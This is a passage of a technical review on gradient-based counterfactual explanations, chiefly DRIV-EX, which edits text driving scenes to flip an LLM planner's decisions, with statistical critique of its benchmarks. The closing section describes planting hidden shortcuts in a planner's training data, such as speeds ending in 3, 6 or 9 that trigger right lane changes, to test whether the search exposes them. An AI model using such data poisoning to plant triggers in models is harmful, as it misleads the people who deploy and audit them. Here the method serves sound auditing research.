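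The squared distances from "truck" are 2 for "car", 0.8 for "van" and 0 for "truck" itself. The logit vector has length $\sqrt{4^2 + 0^2 + 3^2} = 5$ and the distance vector has length 2.15, so $r_i = 2.32$. With $w = 1$, the logit for "car" drops from 4 to $4 - 2.32 \times 2 = -0.64$. The logit for "truck" stays at 3, so the decoder outputs "truck".

DRIV-EX adds a second bias that pulls the decoder towards the original token. This bias uses the same formulas, with $x^o_i$ in place of the projected token, and has its own weight $w'$. The last column of the table includes this bias at $w' = 0.5$.

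| Token | Fluency logit | Distance² from "truck" | After first bias | Distance² from "car" | After both biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 4 | 2.0 | −0.64 | 0 | −0.64 |
| van | 0 | 0.8 | −1.86 | 0.4 | −2.35 |
| truck | 3 | 0 | 3.00 | 2.0 | 0.55 |

"Truck" still has the highest score, but by a much smaller margin. If $w'$ were also 1, the score for "truck" would fall to −1.90 and the decoder would go back to "car". The second bias therefore blocks changes that have only weak support from the search or the fluency model.

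The second bias can also produce a compromise between the projected token and the original. Adding the two penalties is equivalent, up to a constant, to penalising the squared distance from a single point between those tokens. If the fluency model gave "van" a logit of 3 as well, "van" would finish at 0.26 and "truck" at 0.14, so the decoder would write "van". Cardiel and colleagues report the best results with $w = 8$ and $w' = 3$. If the scaling factors are similar, these weights put the point about 27% of the way back to the original. The published search range for $w$ ends at 6, so either the range or the value is probably a misprint.

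The scaling factor makes the weights hard to compare between models. Adding 10 to every logit in the example would leave the fluency model's probabilities unchanged, but it would increase the length of the logit vector from 5 to 21.6, making the bias more than four times as strong. Cardiel and colleagues tuned $w$ and $w'$ on Llama3 and used the same values for the other two planners.

### When decoding undoes a flip

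Suppose instead that the soft embedding projects to "van", which is enough to flip the decision. The driving template allows only cars and trucks, so the fluency model gives "van" a low logit. With the original logits of 4, 0 and 3 and the first bias at $w = 1$, the scores are 1.76 for "car", 0 for "van" and −1.47 for "truck". The decoder therefore writes "car", the original word, which restores the original decision.

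DRIV-EX doesn't use this outcome to correct the search. The next round continues from the soft embeddings and computes its loss on their projected tokens, so the loss can be low even if the decoded scene doesn't flip the decision. The only remedy is to run the planner on each decoded scene and discard those that don't flip it.

Each round of DAB starts from the text the language model has just decoded and uses the gradient to sample new preferred tokens. A PEZ-style search that restarted from the decoded text would lose the small movements it had accumulated, and could get stuck like searches that reset to a token after every step. DAB avoids this by jumping directly between tokens.

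It is hard to tell how often decoding undoes a flip in DRIV-EX. For Llama3, PEZ without a decoder flipped 97.3% of the test scenes, while DRIV-EX flipped 64.0%. The two searches used different settings and numbers of rounds, so decoding may not account for the whole difference. But decoding can be expected to undo some flips, because the fluency model and the second bias both work against changes made by the gradient search.

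### Staying close to the original scene

DRIV-EX limits changes through the second bias, the proximity loss and the limit of 50 neighbours per token. Cardiel and colleagues tested these three limits on the 75 Llama3 scenes. As before, a success must pass the tests for the flip, the template and similarity. BERTScore measures similarity by comparing two texts using a language model's embeddings.

| Limits on change | BERTScore | Success | Successful scenes |
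|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 52.0% | 39 |
| Neighbour limit | 97.2% | 50.7% | 38 |
| Second decoding bias | 98.0% | 54.7% | 41 |
| Proximity loss | 98.0% | 58.7% | 44 |
| All three | 98.3% | 61.3% | 46 |

The proximity loss helps most. Cardiel and colleagues say the results confirm a synergy between the three limits, but the success rates offer little support for this. Used separately, one limit adds five successful scenes, another adds two and the third removes one, for a net gain of six. Used together, they add seven. The evidence for synergy is better among successes in which the planner's new path leads to a collision. These rise from 36 to 42 with all three limits, whereas separately the proximity loss adds two, the second bias removes two and the neighbour limit removes one, for a net loss of one.

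All these differences are small, and Cardiel and colleagues chose the method's settings on the same 75 scenes, arguing that there were too few to set some aside for tuning. This tuning may have favoured the full version, which has the most settings to adjust.

### Choosing among the candidates

After 15 rounds, DRIV-EX returns the decoded scene closest to the original among those that flip the decision. This scene may still contain edits that the flip doesn't need. For example, if every decoded scene that flips the decision both lowers a car's speed and changes the length of the planner's own vehicle, choosing the closest one cannot show that lowering the speed would have been enough.

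The selection also ignores the template, on the assumption that decoding has already made the text fluent. But in 47 of Qwen2.5's 90 scenes, the returned text broke the template at least once, for example with a number outside the range of the training data. A program can check the template, so the selection could prefer well-formed scenes with almost no extra computation. This would help only when at least one scene that flips the decision is well formed.

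### Restoring the original tokens

Cardiel and colleagues propose an optional refinement step to remove unneeded edits. It divides the changed tokens into groups of neighbours, tries every combination of restoring some groups and leaving others changed, and returns the best result.

One of their counterfactuals changes the forward speed of the planner's own vehicle and lowers another vehicle's speed from 98.21 to 93.21 km/h. If each change forms one group, there are four possible versions of the text. The version with neither change is the original scene and the version with both is the counterfactual itself, so only the two versions with a single change need testing. If either change alone flips the decision, the other is unnecessary.

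With $g$ groups, there are $2^g$ versions. Llama3's counterfactuals average 2.8 groups, or about seven versions, which the planner can usually process in a single batch. Trying every combination is possible because the search has already reduced the problem to a few edits, whereas the full set of possible scenes is far too large.

The table shows the percentage of scenes that pass each test before and after refinement.

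| Planner | Decision flipped | Fits the template | Similar enough | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 | 64.0 → 66.7 | 88.0 → 90.7 | 96.0 → 96.0 | 61.3 → 65.3 |
| Mistral | 83.7 → 85.7 | 79.6 → 83.7 | 95.9 → 98.0 | 69.4 → 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 58.9 → 71.1 | 47.8 → 67.8 | 73.3 → 87.8 | 34.4 → 55.6 |

Restoring original tokens makes a scene more similar to the original, and it can repair the template by removing a malformed edit. More surprisingly, it also raised the flip rate. In 11 of the Qwen2.5 scenes, the full set of edits failed to flip the decision but a smaller set succeeded, so some of the edits must have worked against the target.

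This can happen because the search changes many tokens at once. Suppose the target needs to gain 1.0 in logit relative to its strongest rival. Lowering a car's speed adds 1.5, but changing another vehicle from a car to a truck subtracts 0.8. Together they add only 0.7, so the decision stays the same. Restoring "car" brings the gain back to 1.5, which is enough to flip the decision.

An unrefined counterfactual can therefore mislead a reader by including edits that have no effect on the decision, like the change of gender in the loan example, or edits that make the target decision less likely. The table probably understates how common such edits are, because when refinement removes an unneeded edit from a counterfactual that was already a success, the percentages change only if that edit affects one of the tests.

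Refinement makes the list of edits as short as it can, but it doesn't shrink the edits that remain. For example, it can restore a speed of 93.21 km/h to the original 98.21, but it cannot try 96. It could be extended to test the midpoint, 95.71, and keep halving the interval. Five tests would locate the speed at which the decision changes to within 0.16 km/h, as long as it changes only once in that range. This would work for numbers but not for vehicle types or positions.

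Trimming edits after the flip has an advantage over asking for a very small change from the start. *CREST* (2023), which describes another method for writing counterfactual text, reports that optimising directly for closeness can make the results less valid and less fluent. It also describes MiCE's later trimming stage, which uses binary search and needs a lot of computation. DRIV-EX's refinement needs little computation because it has few groups to test, and it can reject any version that loses the flip.

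### Decoding a whole-sentence vector

Another approach represents the whole text as a single vector, shifts that vector, and uses a trained inversion model to write a sentence that matches the shifted vector. *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024) proposed this method for turning edited vectors into text. The inversion model vec2text, from *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), writes a first guess, then repeatedly corrects it by comparing its vector with the target. In its best setting, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly, according to *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026).

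*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) used this kind of inversion to change the gender in 628 short biographies. In the new texts, 85% of the gendered words matched the target gender, but other details changed too. In one biography, a man had a degree from a college in Pennsylvania and a doctorate from the University of South Carolina. In the version about a woman, the college was in South Carolina and the doctorate was from a university in Pennsylvania.

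Saillenfest measured this damage by comparing the texts with correct counterfactuals, made by swapping only the gendered words. The comparison used BLEU, which scores overlap in word sequences out of 100. Inverting the vectors of the correct counterfactuals gave 78.7, so inversion alone introduces some errors. Inverting MUtE's shifted vectors gave 32.9. A simpler shift reached 60.5, but only 65% of its gendered words matched the target.

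MUtE changes a concept such as gender, not a particular model's decision, so its texts would still have to be tested to see whether they flip a decision. Refinement would also be harder. The new sentence can differ from the original in length and word order, so a program could no longer restore the original tokens position by position.

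## Measuring success and comparing the methods

A method can score well on any single measure while doing badly on others. Returning the original scene unchanged gives perfect similarity but never flips the decision. Returning a different recorded scene in which the planner already makes the target decision always flips the decision and keeps the text natural, but it explains nothing about the original scene. Replacing a speed with a stray word may flip the decision with one edit, but the resulting text doesn't resemble any real input.

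Cardiel and colleagues count a counterfactual as a success only if it passes three tests. The target token must rank first at step $T$, every item must fit the template, and the BERTScore similarity to the original must be at least 0.95. The success rate is the share of scenes that pass all three, so it cannot exceed the lowest of the separate pass rates.

### Scoring the decision and the text

The decision test should run in a fresh context, because text left over from earlier steps can change the result. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) asked language models to rewrite school maths problems so that the answer would become a given number. Mistral-Small-24B reached the requested number on 86% of its rewritten problems when its original answer and the request were still in context, and on none of them when the context contained only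 the new problem.

The template test gives only a yes or no for each scene. To measure fluency on a scale, Cardiel and colleagues take the probability of the least likely editable token:

$$\min_{j \in \text{editable}} P_F(x_j \mid x_{<j}),$$

where $P_F$ comes from the fluency model. Perplexity can average away a single bad edit, but this minimum can't.

For Llama3, real scenes score 0.004 on this measure, DRIV-EX's scenes score 0.001, and PEZ's score 0.0002. For Mistral, real scenes score 0.03 and DRIV-EX's score 0.004. The success rule doesn't include this measure, so a scene can count as a success even if it contains a value that is well formed but unusual for its context.

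Hong and Roth (2026) argue in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* that flip rate and text similarity only approximate the quality of a counterfactual, because they don't measure whether people can use an explanation to predict what the model will do. Cardiel and colleagues did not measure this.

### Setting the similarity threshold

BERTScore compares two texts token by token. A language model turns each token into a vector that depends on its context. The score then matches every token with the most similar token in the other text and averages the similarities:

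$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j \cos(h_i, \hat{h}_j),$$

where $h_i$ and $\hat{h}_j$ are the vectors of the two texts. The usual version does this in both directions and combines the results.

Cardiel and colleagues set the threshold at 95%, based on two reference values. The first came from 12,000 random pairs of scenes with equal numbers of vehicles, which scored 86.4% on average. Even unrelated scenes score this high because they share the template's fixed wording. The second came from changing a single item, such as one vehicle's speed, which gave an average of 98.9%. The threshold had to be below 98.9%, since some decisions may flip only after several changes, but far above what random pairs usually reach.

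A single edit therefore lowers a scene's score by 1.1 points on average. If these reductions added up, a scene could still pass after four average edits but would fail after five.

The size of an edit may matter much less than the number of edits. In *FinNuE*, Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested BERTScore on financial sentences that differed only in their numbers. The similarity score for "Revenue increased by 4%." was higher when it was compared with the same sentence using 40% (0.976) than with 3.56% (0.964). One reason is that "3.56" splits into several tokens, while "4" and "40" are one token each and share a digit.

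BERTScore did better when it compared only the closest and farthest variants of one sentence, ranking them correctly for 92% of random changes. When it had to identify which of two different sentences had changed less, accuracy fell to 48% on changes such as shifted dates and extra decimals, which is no better than guessing. Huang and colleagues used two BERT models, whereas Cardiel and colleagues used the larger DeBERTa, so the weakness may be milder in the driving scenes. But the 0.95 test could well treat a scene whose speed changed by 1 km/h and one whose speed changed by 40 km/h as almost equally similar to the original. A program can read the numbers out of the template, so it could instead divide the size of each change by how much that item typically varies and add up the results, as Wachter and colleagues did for tabular data.

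### Results on the driving planners

Cardiel and colleagues drew the test scenes from the 24,000 they held out from training. In 809 of these, the recorded driver's path could have led to a collision within four seconds if the other vehicles kept their speed. For each planner, they kept the scenes where it chose a safe manoeuvre and used the recorded manoeuvre as the target. This left 75 scenes for Llama3, 49 for Mistral and 90 for Qwen2.5. In 71 of the Llama3 scenes, the search has to change the decision from "keep lane" to a lane change. A real driver did change lanes in these scenes, so they may lie closer to the decision boundary than ordinary ones, which would make the decision easier to flip for every method.

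The baselines are PEZ, DAB and the token-swapping method GCG. All three can include the proximity loss. Cardiel and colleagues also adapted PEZ by limiting each token to neighbours of the original token, and DAB by biasing its decoder towards the original text. The table shows the percentage of Llama3 scenes that pass each test.

| Method | Decision flipped | Fits the template | Similar enough | Success |
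|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAB | 100.0 | 86.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Adapted DAB | 46.7 | 100.0 | 94.7 | 41.3 |
| PEZ | 97.3 | 45.3 | 81.3 | 45.3 |
| Adapted PEZ | 97.3 | 49.3 | 86.7 | 49.3 |
| GCG | 98.7 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 58.7 |
| DRIV-EX | 64.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 61.3 |

DRIV-EX would rank fifth out of six by flip rate alone. PEZ flips 73 of the 75 decisions, but only 34 of its scenes fit the template, and those 34 are its successes. DRIV-EX flips only 48 decisions, but 46 of those scenes also pass the other tests. PEZ and GCG fail mainly by producing malformed scenes, while DRIV-EX fails mainly by leaving the decision unchanged. An auditor who wants to explain the decision for a particular scene could run both GCG and DRIV-EX, since one may succeed where the other fails.

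The next table gives the success rates for all three planners, with the number of successful scenes in brackets.

| Method | Rounds | Llama3 (75) | Mistral (49) | Qwen2.5 (90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAB | 15 | 33.3% (25) | 24.5% (12) | 7.8% (7) |
| Adapted DAB | 15 | 41.3% (31) | 38.8% (19) | 24.4% (22) |
| PEZ | 150 | 45.3% (34) | 42.9% (21) | 23.3% (21) |
| Adapted PEZ | 150 | 49.3% (37) | 57.1% (28) | 30.0% (27) |
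| GCG | 6 | 58.7% (44) | 20.4% (10) | 13.3% (12) |
| DRIV-EX | 15 | 61.3% (46) | 69.4% (34) | 34.4% (31) |

DRIV-EX has the highest success rate on every planner. The next best method is GCG on Llama3 and adapted PEZ on Mistral and Qwen2.5. GCG does much worse on those two models, where it still flips most decisions but its text rarely fits the template. Cardiel and colleagues suspect that GCG is sensitive to how a model's token vectors are arranged.

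Cardiel and colleagues gave DRIV-EX and DAB 15 rounds and PEZ 150 to make their computing budgets comparable, because a round of DRIV-EX or DAB includes writing out a whole scene and takes much longer than a round of PEZ. GCG used about five times as much computation as the others because it tests hundreds of candidates per round, but on Llama3 it hardly improved after the third of its six rounds. PEZ was competitive at small budgets but levelled off, while DRIV-EX kept improving and had overtaken all the others by round 15, so the ranking depends partly on how long the methods run.

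For a safety audit, Cardiel and colleagues also count the successes in which the planner's new path leads to a collision. DRIV-EX finds more of these than GCG for Llama3 (42 to 33), but one fewer than adapted PEZ for Qwen2.5 (20 to 21).

### What such small test sets can establish

On Llama3, DRIV-EX's lead over GCG is two scenes. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, explain how to express the uncertainty in such results. The common method assumes that an average over the test items follows a bell curve. In their simulations with 100 items, the resulting "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and they were less reliable still with fewer items. For a single success rate, they recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval:

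$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of scenes and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. For DRIV-EX on Llama3 this gives 50% to 72%, and for GCG 47% to 69%.

Overlapping intervals don't settle the comparison, because both methods were tested on the same scenes. A sharper test uses only the scenes where exactly one method succeeded. If the methods were equally good, each would have an even chance of being the one that succeeded. The evidence for DRIV-EX is strongest if GCG never succeeded where DRIV-EX failed, because then DRIV-EX succeeded alone on two scenes and GCG on none. But even then, if the methods were equally good, one of them would win both scenes half the time, so the result wouldn't show that DRIV-EX is better.

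DRIV-EX leads adapted PEZ by four scenes on Qwen2.5, which is too few to rule out chance. Even if the methods differed only on those four scenes, a split that one-sided would happen by chance one time in eight. The six-scene lead on Mistral would be significant at the usual 5% level only if adapted PEZ never succeeded where DRIV-EX failed. The nine-scene lead on Llama3 would be significant if adapted PEZ succeeded in at most four scenes where DRIV-EX failed. DRIV-EX's lead over GCG on Mistral and Qwen2.5 is too large to be due to chance, however their successes overlap. Publishing the result for each scene would settle the closer cases.

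### Tuning on the test scenes

Cardiel and colleagues tuned every method, including DRIV-EX, on the 75 Llama3 scenes in the comparison. They did this partly because they had few scenes. They also argue that, since the purpose is to explain particular decisions, one should use whatever settings explain those decisions best.

That reason is sound for someone using the method. Tuning cannot make an invalid counterfactual valid, because the planner either changes its decision or doesn't. But it is a weaker defence of the ranking, because a method with more settings has more chances to fit the peculiarities of 75 scenes. Cardiel and colleagues list seven settings for DRIV-EX and three for GCG. The best values for two of GCG's settings lie at the ends of the ranges they tried, so a wider search might have improved its results.

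Data was also scarce partly because the test used only dangerous scenes. Thousands of ordinary held-out scenes were available, and tuning on those would have left all 75 dangerous scenes for the test.

As further evidence against overfitting, Cardiel and colleagues note that the Llama3 settings also worked on Mistral and Qwen2.5, which split the editable items into 55 tokens on average, compared with 33 for Llama3. This shows that the settings carry over to other planners. It is weaker evidence that they carry over to new scenes, since 45 of the 49 Mistral scenes and 69 of the 90 Qwen2.5 scenes are also in the Llama3 set.

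Two missing baselines matter as much as the tuning. Cardiel and colleagues adapted PEZ and DAB to the task but report no adapted GCG. On Llama3, almost all of GCG's failures were template errors. Since GCG already tests complete texts, a version that discarded malformed candidates before choosing among them might do considerably better. They also report refinement only for DRIV-EX, although refinement can remove malformed items, which are the main problem for PEZ and GCG. DRIV-EX's success rates after refinement should therefore not be compared with the baselines' unrefined rates.

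### Earlier comparisons on text classifiers

The older evidence comes from BERT-type classifiers, which are much smaller than the driving planners. Pope and Fern compared CLOSS with methods for generating adversarial examples because they could not find a counterfactual method with public code. HotFlip uses gradients to estimate the effect of each token swap, then runs a beam search. BAE and BERT-Attack take replacements from a masked language model, which is trained to fill in hidden words. BAE hides the original word first, while BERT-Attack leaves it visible.

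Adversarial methods normally include rules that preserve the text's meaning, but a counterfactual doesn't need to preserve it. Pope and Fern removed these rules to make the comparison fair, and BAE's failure rate on film reviews fell from 69.4% to 16.6%. The table shows results for RoBERTa on those reviews and on QNLI, the task of deciding whether a passage answers a question, with these rules removed from BAE and BERT-Attack.

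| Method | Reviews: failed | Tokens changed | Perplexity | QNLI: failed | Tokens changed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOSS | 4.2% | 3.1% | 72.4 | 5.1% | 3.3% | 92.4 |
| Tuned HotFlip | 7.1% | 5.1% | 122 | 3.4% | 4.0% | 125 |
| BERT-Attack | 6.3% | 4.4% | 78.2 | 6.7% | 4.0% | 87.1 |
| BAE | 16.6% | 5.7% | 107 | 6.8% | 4.2% | 104 |

CLOSS changes the fewest tokens on both tasks, but on QNLI HotFlip flips more decisions and BERT-Attack produces slightly more natural text. CLOSS also runs the classifier more often, averaging 455 runs per text on QNLI, compared with 90 for HotFlip and 172 for BERT-Attack.

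Tuning mattered more than the choice of method. With its default settings, HotFlip failed on 37.0% of the reviews. Pope and Fern cut the failure rate to 7.1% by widening HotFlip's beam from 10 to 100 and making it spread its edits over different positions. That reduction is about ten times the remaining gap between HotFlip and CLOSS.

Eight people also ranked counterfactuals of 100 short reviews by grammar. CLOSS had an average rank of 1.54, BERT-Attack 1.68 and HotFlip 2.50, where 1 is best. The difference between CLOSS and HotFlip was statistically significant. The ranking covers only the easier cases because it includes only reviews on which all three methods succeeded.

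McAleese and Keane later tested five methods on a BERT classifier, using 1,000 texts from each of two tasks, including SST-2, which consists of short film-review sentences. The methods were CLOSS, HotFlip, Polyjuice and two versions of FIZLE. Polyjuice is a version of GPT-2 trained to write general-purpose counterfactuals. FIZLE prompts a large language model, here GPT-4-Turbo, to write counterfactuals, and its guided version first prompts the model for the important words. Similarity is one minus the normalised edit distance.

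| Method | SST-2: flipped | Similarity | Perplexity | QNLI: flipped | Similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOSS, no optimisation | 96% | 0.75 | 489 | 99% | 0.95 | 102 |
| HotFlip | 63% | 0.86 | 653 | 88% | 0.92 | 132 |
| FIZLE, simple | 88% | 0.70 | 277 | 42% | 0.77 | 69 |
| FIZLE, guided | 85% | 0.72 | 312 | 26% | 0.85 | 80 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 0.53 | 139 | 39% | 0.69 | 80 |

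McAleese and Keane conclude that methods with access to gradients are better at flipping the decision, while large language models write more natural text. But they tested the variant of CLOSS that leaves out embedding optimisation, so its high flip rates are not evidence for searching in embedding space and, if anything, show that a search can do well without it.

Gradients may not explain the difference either. Part of the advantage of search may come simply from checking the answer and trying again. CLOSS runs the classifier hundreds of times on each text and stops when the label flips, whereas FIZLE writes its answer without testing it. In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) let a language model revise its counterfactuals using feedback that included the classifier's confidence and the importance of each word. They report a better balance of validity and minimality than three existing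 methods.

### Asking the model for its own counterfactual

The alternative that takes the least computation is to ask the model what change would have altered its decision. This needs no access to the model's weights, but the model's explanation may be wrong. In one of Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' examples, Llama-3.1-70B had to revise a problem about a box of sweets so that its answer would be 25. It changed one quantity in the problem from 2 pounds to 3 pounds, which makes the correct answer 22, and then answered the revised problem with 26.

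For most texts, nobody knows the smallest change that would flip the decision, so a study can measure how large an edit is but not how much of it was unnecessary. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues avoided this problem by using tasks with few enough possible inputs to test them all. In one, the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 from their age and level of education. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, there are 1,920 possible inputs. They ran each model on every input to map its whole decision boundary and find the nearest valid counterfactual for each input. Two similar tasks covered house prices and heart disease.

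They then scored each valid counterfactual $x'$ by its excess distance,

$$d(x, x') - d(x, x^*),$$

where $x^*$ is the nearest input with the other decision. The distance $d$ divides the change in each feature by that feature's range and averages the results, so 1 means moving from one extreme of the data to the other.

When asked simply for a counterfactual on the income task, the seven models gave a valid one 97.14% of the time on average. When asked for the smallest change that would flip the decision, they did so 36.30% of the time. Without the request for a small change, OpenAI's o3 was valid every time on all three tasks, but its excess distances were 0.16, 0.42 and 0.50. For house prices, it often gave the largest house in the data, which flips the decision but gives little information about where the boundary lies. When o3 was asked for minimal edits, only about 40% of its answers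 were valid, though these overshot by only 0.01 to 0.02. Across all models and tasks, the share of answers that exactly matched a nearest counterfactual rose from 2.89% to 14.9% when the models were asked for minimal edits.

The models' decisions were too stable for inconsistency to explain the invalid counterfactuals. When Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of the invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under every wording. Poor arithmetic does not explain them either, at least for o3, which always picked the closest of four inputs in a separate test. Another possible cause is that models do not try to predict their own decisions. DeepSeek-R1 70B never tried to do so in 30 examples of its written reasoning, and it often treated the classifier as some other system. Instructing it to predict its own decision raised validity only from 21.44%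 to 23.34%.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) found that larger models tended to have higher flip rates. They tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models on film reviews and on judging whether one statement follows from another. On the reviews, the flip rate rose from 3.0% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama to 82.4% for the 70-billion one, and from 16.6% for the smallest Qwen model to 94.0% for the largest. Across all settings, the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size.

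Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance, but they required counterfactuals to be both valid and close to a known minimum. Kalyvas and colleagues measured closeness only by how much of the original text survived, and they state that this does not establish minimality. In their study, closeness had a much weaker link with model size than the flip rate did. Larger models may therefore be better at changing the decision without being much better at finding the smallest edit that changes it. Neither study included models released in 2026, so current models may do better at both.

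In the newer study, asking for smaller edits could either lower or raise their validity. When Kalyvas and colleagues had the largest Qwen model name the decisive words before editing them, its edits to reviews became smaller and its flip rate fell from 94.0% to 82.9%. The same instruction also made the 8-billion-parameter Llama's edits smaller, but its flip rate rose from 79.9% to 93.5%.

A model's other explanations can still be useful when its counterfactuals are poor. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that a model's explanations help predict its answers on similar inputs from real datasets. An explanation can correctly identify age as a factor in a decision without giving the age at which the decision changes.

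The driving planners can't be included directly in such a comparison because, as Cardiel and colleagues point out, they produce answers in a fixed format and can't respond to a request for an edited scene. A general-purpose model could instead write the edited scenes, test them on the planner and revise them, as in *iFlip*. Cardiel and colleagues did not include such a baseline, so it remains unclear whether gradients improve the results on this task enough to justify using them.

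### Scoring an embedding search on a complete grid

Neither Pope and Fern nor Cardiel and colleagues scored their searches against a known smallest change. A driving counterfactual that meets the 0.95 similarity threshold is close to the original, and refinement tests whether any of its edits are unnecessary, but a smaller change could still exist elsewhere in the scene.

In a restricted version of the driving task, a search could change only the forward and sideways velocity of the planner's own vehicle, with 40 allowed values for each. Running the planner on all 1,600 versions of a scene would reveal the smallest change that flips its decision. DRIV-EX, PEZ and GCG could then be scored on validity, how often they find that smallest change, and how much larger their changes are when they miss it. The income task would also allow a direct comparison with self-explanation, since a gradient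 search could run on the same open models. When asked for minimal changes in that task, Llama 3.3 70B found a nearest counterfactual for 8.8% of the inputs.

On a grid this small, trying every input is easier than running an embedding search, so the grid would serve only to calibrate the search before using it on a full scene with 33 editable tokens. The excess distance could still be larger there than on the grid.

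## What the counterfactuals show about a decision boundary

Even a search that scored perfectly on such a grid would return only pairs of inputs, each consisting of an original scene and an edited version that leads to a different decision. One pair supports a narrow conclusion about one scene. Broader claims about the driving planners and the text classifiers come from pooling many pairs and need more checking.

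### What a single pair proves

Suppose the planner keeps its lane when a neighbouring car travels at 98.21 km/h but changes lanes when that car travels at 93.21 km/h, with the rest of the scene the same. The decision in this scene therefore depends on that car's speed. The two speeds are 500 steps of 0.01 km/h apart, and the decision must change during at least one of those steps, so a decision boundary lies within that range. Two runs of the planner, one at each speed, are enough to confirm this.

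Two runs are enough only if the model always gives the same output for the same input. Beckers, in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, considers models that sample their output. Suppose the prompt $x$ produced the output $y$, and we want to know what a different prompt $x^*$ might have produced. Beckers argues that the general answer is simply what the model does when someone gives it $x^*$:

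$$P^*(Y^* = y^* \mid Y = y, X = x, X^* = x^*) = P(Y = y^* \mid X = x^*).$$

The original output has no effect on the right-hand side. Other definitions tie the new output to the original, which tends to keep the two similar. Beckers points out that this is the wrong bias for counterfactual explanations, where a small change in the input should produce a very different output. For a planner that samples its output, the pair therefore shows a change in probabilities, such as a rise in the chance of a lane change from 5% to 80%.

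The pair doesn't show where the nearest crossing is. A change of 1 km/h might have been enough to alter the decision, or a tiny change to an item that the search never edited. The pair also doesn't show where the boundary lies elsewhere, such as whether the planner would still change lanes if the slower car were ten metres further away. Learning that requires running the planner on a grid of scenes. Peng and colleagues built four such grids to test their planner in emergencies. One combined six speeds for a braking vehicle at the left front, from 0 to 50 km/h, with ten distances from 10 to 100 metres. They illustrated the results with one example scene per grid, but the decisions in all 60 scenes of this grid would trace the boundary across speed and distance.

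The pair also does not identify the only cause of the decision. Suppose a counterfactual flips the decision with two edits, one that changes the vehicle's own speed and one that slows down a neighbour. Finding out which edits matter requires restoring each one separately.

| A alone | B alone | Conclusion for this scene |
|---|---|---|
| flips | does not flip | A is enough, and B is unnecessary |
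| flips | flips | either is enough |
| does not flip | does not flip | both are needed |

In the second row, the decision stays flipped when either A or B is restored alone. Someone who restores one edit at a time, and dismisses any edit that can be restored without reversing the flip, would wrongly dismiss both. DRIV-EX's refinement step tries every combination, so it can distinguish the cases in the table. But it tests only the edits that the search made, and another search might have flipped the same decision by changing something else.

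### Recovering a planted shortcut

A counterfactual search is meant to reveal what a model relies on, but its results are hard to check on an ordinary model because nobody knows what that model relies on. Cardiel and colleagues therefore trained two versions of the Llama3 planner on data with a planted shortcut. In examples where the answer was a right lane change, the planner's own vehicle was always a truck, never a car, in the first version's data, and the speed of every surrounding vehicle ended in 3, 6 or 9 in the second version's data. In the scene from the first section, for instance, they changed 110.41 km/h to 110.49 and 101.70 to 101.79.

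The altered planners performed about as well as normal ones on data that contained the same shortcut, but their safety got much worse when the shortcut was absent or reversed. An ordinary accuracy test on data from the same source would therefore have missed the problem.

Cardiel and colleagues then ran DRIV-EX on both planners and counted how often successful counterfactuals changed the tokens that carried the shortcut. They call a change "revealing" if the new value also fits the planted rule.

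| Planted shortcut | Counterfactuals | Shortcut tokens changed | Revealing changes | Other tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own vehicle type | 19 | 89.5% | 84.2% | 8.0% |
| Last digit of neighbours' speeds | 135 | 52.9% | 34.0% | 5.3% |

The percentages for vehicle type correspond to 17 and 16 of the 19 counterfactuals. With so few cases, the Wilson interval for the first percentage is wide, from 69% to 97%, but still far above 8%. In the other two counterfactuals, the search flipped the decision without changing the vehicle type, so even for a planner with a strong planted shortcut, other changes could move it across the decision boundary.

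The 52.9% figure for the digit shortcut probably counts token positions, since no whole number out of 135 gives that percentage. A scene has one such position for every surrounding vehicle, and a search for small changes need not alter all of them if two or three are enough. The lower figures for this shortcut therefore don't mean that the search missed it half the time. Changes that reveal the shortcut are also more frequent than chance would produce. If the target is a right lane change, a random two-digit decimal would end in 3, 6 or 9 about 30% of the time. About 64% of the decimals that DRIV-EX changed were changed in line with the rule.

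The digit shortcut also shows that one crossing reveals little about a boundary's shape. If a planner follows the rule perfectly in a scene with one neighbour, its decision changes six times as that neighbour's speed rises from 110.40 to 110.50 km/h. A counterfactual that lowers the speed from 110.40 to 105.43 would look like evidence that the planner responds to slower traffic, even though only the final digit, 3, affected the decision.

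Vehicle type needs one more control because Peng and colleagues had already linked trucks to right lane changes in the original training data. When a truck moved right, their labelling program added a remark that the vehicle was a truck, because trucks normally travel in the right lane. An ordinary planner may therefore respond to vehicle type too, so it is better to compare the vehicle-type token in the altered planner with the same token in an ordinary planner than with other tokens in the altered one. The published results partly allow this comparison. In the ordinary Llama3 planner's counterfactuals for right lane changes, sideways velocity stands out, and edits to surrounding vehicles have little effect. The planted rules therefore seem to explain most of the pattern.

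Other researchers test explanation methods in the same way. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) uses simple word patterns as known shortcuts to judge methods that highlight the important words in a text. Some settings that earlier work had dismissed exposed the shortcuts better than the recommended ones. Without known shortcuts, researchers would have had to judge the highlights by how sensible they looked.

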